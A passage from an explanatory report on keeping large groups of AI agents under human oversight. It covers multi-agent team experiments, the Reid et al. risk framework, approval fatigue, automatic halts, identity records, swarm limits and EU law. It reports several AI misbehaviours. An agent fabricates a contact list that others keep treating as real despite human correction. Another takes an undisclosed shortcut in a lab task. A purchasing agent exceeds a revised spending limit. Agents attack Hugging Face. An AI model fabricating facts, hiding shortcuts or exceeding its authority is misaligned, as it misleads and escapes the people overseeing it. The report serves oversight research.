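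OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed the pair's user data to solve the problem. It acknowledged that the pair reached the forced Euler result first. But it added that "while unlikely, we cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the two approaches appear to be different, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

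Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. The Clay Institute's list includes the versions with a force, so agents could have received them without any inside information. The agents also first solved the Euler problem without a force, whereas copying the drafts would more naturally have led to the version with one. None of this rules out a subtler influence through training, which usually erases the record of where an idea came from. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that no evidence proves the model was trained on the private work. As far as public reports show, nobody has settled the question since.

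The rumour, at least, clearly led OpenAI to spend millions of dollars on a search that happened to succeed. It was unchecked and false, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved a Clay problem at that point. Willison points out that knowing a solution exists may now be enough for a company with many agents to find it first. Mathematicians who keep their drafts private may therefore still lose a race if word gets out that they have succeeded.

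### Agent teams without a proof checker

Most work that companies give to agents has no equivalent of Lean to check it, so other agents have to catch the mistakes. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how well this works on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure, and gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets.

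In independent teams, agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. Centralised teams had a coordinator that assigned and checked work. Agents in decentralised teams debated with each other, and hybrid teams used both a coordinator and debate.

| Structure | Tasks solved | Error amplification in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 |
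| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The last column is easy to misread. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), for example, cites 17.2 and 4.4 alongside a theorem about failure rates. But the figures estimate how much extra work the agents did because of coordination failures. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so no team could have failed even twice as often. The ratio of failure rates is:

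independent: 63.0% / 53.4% = 1.18

centralised: 53.7% / 53.4% = 1.01

Kim, Gu and colleagues themselves put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. They also found that the amplification figures did not significantly predict success after accounting for other team features. The results still support checking, since the independent teams did worst overall, but adding a coordinator mostly brought a team back to the level of a single agent.

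The averages combine very different results across tasks. On financial analysis, centralised teams solved 63.1% of tasks, compared with 34.9% for single agents, because the agents in a team could research filings, news and operations separately. On a Minecraft planning test, where each step depends on the one before, centralised teams solved 28.2%, compared with 56.8% for single agents.

These experiments used teams of at most nine agents and an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial. Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that when more than three or four agents share a fixed budget, each has too little to reason well. OpenAI's agents averaged about 13 million tokens each, so this limit did not apply to them. A company that can't spend millions of dollars on one problem may well face that limit.

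*From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes more recent experiments that planted a false claim in the instructions of a team's first agent and counted how many other agents adopted it. In teams that worked as a chain, the claim spread one agent at a time. When an agent received it from several others, each repetition made adoption more likely. For instance, if one mention has a 20% chance of convincing an agent, three independent mentions have a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³). A coordinator that reads every agent's reports may encounter the false claim more often than any other agent, and if it runs on the same model, it may also accept the claim for the same reasons.

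## Proposals for keeping large groups of agents under human oversight

Most groups of agents have no proof checker, so people have to catch what the agents miss or make rules that limit the damage. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe how such oversight fails and what might prevent these failures. They wrote this framework at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, for the Australian government. For each failure, they list possible controls, drawn from published research and conversations with companies, and leave the choice to whoever runs the agents.

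The framework distinguishes three settings by who can make rules for all the agents involved. In the first, one organisation runs every agent and can change or stop any of them. In the second, several organisations' agents interact under common rules, as in an online marketplace. In the third, agents interact with unfamiliar agents on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. Reid and colleagues found that in mid-2026 few companies deliberately connected agents, even internally. Much of their discussion of the open internet is therefore about what could happen and is not a prediction.

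### Five ways oversight fails

Agents can produce more than reviewers can check. Tired reviewers start to trust whatever they see, approve by reflex and gradually lose the skill to judge the work. This is hard to notice from outside because approvals keep coming. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing or pausing agents when requests exceed it. An organisation can also plant known errors among the requests and count how many its reviewers catch.

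People may also be unable to follow what agents tell one another. The reasons for one decision can be scattered across many agents' records, and agents may drift into a shorthand that only they use. The proposed control is to record every handover on a standard form that states the goal, task, sender and receiver in plain language. Reviewers would sometimes have to reconstruct a finished job from these forms, to test whether it can be done. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that a clear form can still misstate why an agent acted.

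A company that monitors its own agents perfectly can still miss patterns that are visible only across companies, such as its agents acting the same way at the same time as everyone else's. Detecting such patterns requires shared monitoring that combines data from all participants, and a duty for participants to report incidents to one another.

It can be impossible to tell which agent caused an outcome or who is responsible for it. Reid and colleagues propose giving every running agent its own identity, linked to a named owner, and having each organisation sign the records of what its agents did. Sometimes even complete records won't identify a culprit, because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm.

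Lastly, the agents' shared beliefs can drift from the facts. Reid and colleagues give an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list, until somebody intervened.

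The people in this case saw and understood what was happening, but telling the agents the truth did not work while the file was still there. The suggested controls are to label each shared file with its author and the evidence it is based on, and to recheck important facts regularly against a source outside the group.

### Three purchasing agents and a rumour

An invented example shows how these controls fit together. Three furniture makers, A, B and C, each have an agent that buys packaging from the same supplier through an online marketplace. Each agent normally orders 100 pallets a week, and the supplier can deliver 600. The marketplace has a notice board that all the agents can read.

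Buyer A's agent misreads a notice about a closed loading bay and posts that a supplier is stopping production. It then orders 300 pallets. Buyer B's agent reads the post, repeats the warning and orders 300 too. Buyer C's agent sees warnings from two buyers and does the same. The supplier now has orders for 900 pallets and runs out, which seems to confirm the rumour.

A manager asked to approve one of these orders would probably do so, because the order is within the spending limit and, by the time C's manager sees it, two other firms have reported the shortage. A good handover form would give the source of the claim, and a provenance record would show that B's warning came from A's. C's manager would then know that there was only one original report and that nobody had checked it.

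The marketplace has information that none of the firms has. Suppose each firm triples its order on about one day in 100 for reasons of its own. An alarm at one firm would then be routine, but if the firms decided independently, the chance of all three doing so on a given day would be:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000,000

The three orders almost certainly have a common cause. That cause could be a real shortage, so the marketplace should not cancel the orders, but it has good reason to hold them for an hour and ask the supplier.

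Identity records would let the marketplace trace the first post to firm A, but they wouldn't settle who was to blame. This is because one tripled order would have brought the total to only 500 pallets, which the supplier could have delivered.

The simplest control would also have worked earliest. If B's agent had asked the supplier about its stock before ordering, the rumour would have spread no further. On the open internet, the three agents would have had no marketplace to hold the orders, and each firm could have relied only on its own checks and order limits.

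### Approval by people

The most familiar proposal is to have a person approve important actions. The person can stop a payment or a deletion before it happens, and can apply knowledge missing from the agent's instructions. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes people using such knowledge in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks.

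One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. The result happened to fall within the permitted margin, so checking only the answer would have missed the error. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know what a system can and can't do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. They cite a study in which five agents had to find which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

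The number of reviewers an organisation needs follows from four quantities:

reviewers = *N* × *r* × *s* × *t* / 60

The number of human reviewers an organisation needs depends on how many agents it runs, how many requests each makes per hour, what share of those requests go to a person and how long each review takes. If 1,000 agents each make six requests an hour and a person spends one minute on every request, the organisation needs 100 reviewers working without a break. Sending only the riskiest 2% of requests to people reduces the number of reviewers to two. But if each of those requests takes 29 minutes to understand, the number rises to 58.

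Even a manageable number of requests can wear people down. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on how supervising automated systems affects people. People who have to approve one request after another stop reading them closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. They also tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Experienced programmers supervising coding agents assumed that the agents would follow their plans and that code was correct if it passed its tests. People who leave the work to machines also lose practice, so they are poorly prepared to take over when they are most needed. Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983.

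Mitchell and colleagues warn that the damage could compound if developers train later models on careless approvals. Their argument is based on other people's studies, not a new experiment. Passi worked on both publications, so the two are not independent. Most of the evidence also concerns one person supervising one system. It gives little reason to expect people to do better with hundreds of agents.

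Approval works better when people have something meaningful they can check quickly. A researcher in the fly laboratory used a plot of the left and right front legs' positions. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in turn, something has gone wrong. The plot can still look right, though, when every label is one video frame out. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend adding deliberate pauses that make people think, rotating reviewers, and giving them ways to keep up their skills.

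An approval can also go out of date. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a purchasing agent has permission to spend $20,000 and negotiates for several days. Its manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and agrees to a price above the new limit. Checking again at the moment of purchase would prevent this, and a cooling-off period would give the manager time to cancel.

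### Automatic monitors and halts

The main reason to let software halt agents without waiting for a person is that only software can react as fast as they do. The best precedent is the five-second trading pause during the 2010 flash crash. Reid and colleagues also suggest compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its effect on a market. The delays would dampen feedback loops and give people time to respond before a halt became necessary.

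A halt requires a measurable trigger and someone with the power to stop every participant. A financial exchange has both, because it can track prices and controls trading. For a false belief spreading through a group of agents, a threshold is much harder to define, and no single operator can stop agents that move between platforms. Operators would have to act together, and Reid and colleagues note that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if its halt interrupted other people's business.

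When an agent that supervises others shuts down, those others can carry on with nobody in charge. Shutdown orders therefore have to reach the agents it supervises, and any agents below them, and each agent should have a time limit after which it stops even if no order arrives. OpenAI's planned tool for stopping every run of a test at once addresses the same problem.

Using a second AI system as the monitor may also work in one place and fail in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, which lost money. A later version had better oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive, and performed much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The sums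 were small, but a company that had tested the supervised system only in its own offices would have been misled about how well it worked elsewhere.

### Identity and provenance records

Most other controls depend on knowing whose agents are involved. A marketplace can't suspend a firm's agents if it doesn't know which ones they are, and a count of independent reports means little if one owner can post under many names. Payment companies already do this in a limited way. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy things, and both the merchant and the bank can tell that an agent made the purchase.

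That is possible because a card network decides who may use it. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to issue identities to every agent, and people who run agents on their own computers can ignore a voluntary scheme. Reid and colleagues compare this with website encryption, which became nearly universal after the organisation Let's Encrypt began issuing free, automatic certificates. Technical standards for agent identities exist, but no widely trusted body issues the identities. Withdrawing an identity is also difficult without a central register, especially from agents that run for months.

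Knowing who made a claim doesn't show whether it is true, as with the signatures on OpenAI's message board. Provenance records also show what a claim is based on, but an agent still has to read them and somebody has to check the original source.

### Rules for the places where agents meet

In the magazine *Noema* in November 2026, Bariach and Law focus on the environment rather than the individual agent, and favour rules that shape where and how agents meet. The case for this is strongest when restraint puts a careful firm at a disadvantage. Suppose several firms' agents draw on the same limited service. If one firm tells its agents to use less, its rivals will have more to use, and the service will run out anyway. Reid and colleagues conclude that voluntary restraint can't solve this, but a quota or a price that applies to everyone can. They point to research on fisheries and pastures that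 communities have shared successfully by monitoring use, enforcing quotas and increasing the penalty for repeated violations.

Such rules also don't require anyone to understand how an agent reasons. A notice board could require a source for every factual claim, or hide how many other agents have repeated it, and either rule would affect agents built on any model. But Moltbook's operators found it much easier to change how much agents posted than to make them judge quality, so such rules may work better for controlling quantities than for ensuring that claims are true.

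The greatest weakness of setting rules for the places where agents meet is that somebody has to know the agents can meet there. OpenAI's agents met in a package store that nobody had designed for communication, so nobody had written rules for it. A meeting place on the open internet may have no owner to write them. If there is an owner, it gains power over every firm that has to use the place, and may write rules that favor itself.

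### Outlawing large swarms

The management scholar Tom Davenport has called for a simpler rule that would outlaw large swarms of agents altogether. Inspectors could check a limit on numbers without reading any messages, and it would apply before anything went wrong. It would also address the risk that large groups can behave differently from small ones, as the experiments on conventions showed. Reviewers would have less to read from a smaller group. Reid and colleagues' controls for a single organisation include caps on how many agents one agent may start.

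The number of agents in a group is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Four agents in the AI Village wasted four days on a list that did not exist, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 agents, and a computer could check its result. A strict limit on group size would have ruled out the Navier–Stokes group, the most useful of the three, but allowed the four agents in the AI Village.

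It would also be hard to define what counts as one swarm. The three furniture makers had a single agent each, and thousands of such firms could form a very large group that nobody had launched. A law could apply to a company that starts 10,000 agents on one task, but regulators could hardly decide which of thousands of separate owners had to withdraw. A more defensible version would require a company to show that it could list all its agents, stop them all and check their results before running more than a set number together.

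### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk, including systems from companies elsewhere if people in the EU use the output. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the people responsible must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output, avoid trusting it too readily, and override or stop the system. But the requirement doesn't ensure that anyone can do these things at the speed and volume of a large group of agents.

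Most agents fall under the Act's definition of an AI system, but few of its duties apply unless the system is high-risk. That category covers safety components of certain products and eight areas of use, such as education and the administration of justice, but not buying packaging. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are stricter for models that pose systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these separate duties.

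Gardhouse and colleagues argue that lawmakers designed the Act on the assumptions that a system's boundaries are clear when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each company in the chain has a clear role. The Act relies less on the second assumption than they suggest, since its definition explicitly includes systems that adapt after deployment. But all three assumptions fit groups of agents poorly, because agents join and leave, they change one another's behaviour, and several companies may contribute to one outcome. Even if the furniture makers' agents were high-risk, each firm could show that a person had reviewed its own order, and nobody would have been required to review the three orders together.

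Ordinary law provides some oversight. Agents' purchases and mistakes raise questions of contract law, agency law (the rules for acting on another's behalf) and liability for harm. Applying these laws generally requires identifying a responsible party, and Reid and colleagues point out that this is difficult when many reasonable actions add up to damage. They leave open whether courts can extend existing rules to such cases or legislators need to write new ones.

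### How experts rate the risk

Experts in a survey published in June 2026 rated multi-agent risks as serious, but not at the top of the list. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over five years, including multi-agent risk, which covered conflict, collusion, cascading failures and new security weaknesses. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Experts rated severity only in their own fields, and 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risk.

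The five risks that the experts rated most severe were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Multi-agent risks were not among them. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe above 5% for each of the 24 risks, even if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Only five risks stayed above 10% with precautions, and multi-agent risks were not one of them, so the average estimate for them must have been between 5% and 10%.

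These figures measure how worried the experts were, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities for extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. But the survey ended in November 2025, before Moltbook opened and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the same experts might answer differently now.

For most of the 24 risks, the experts assigned the greatest responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They disagreed about whether companies that supply computing power, cloud services and data should be held responsible for multi-agent risks. Saeri and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different views of how much responsibility falls on those who only make a harm possible, differences that more data would not settle.
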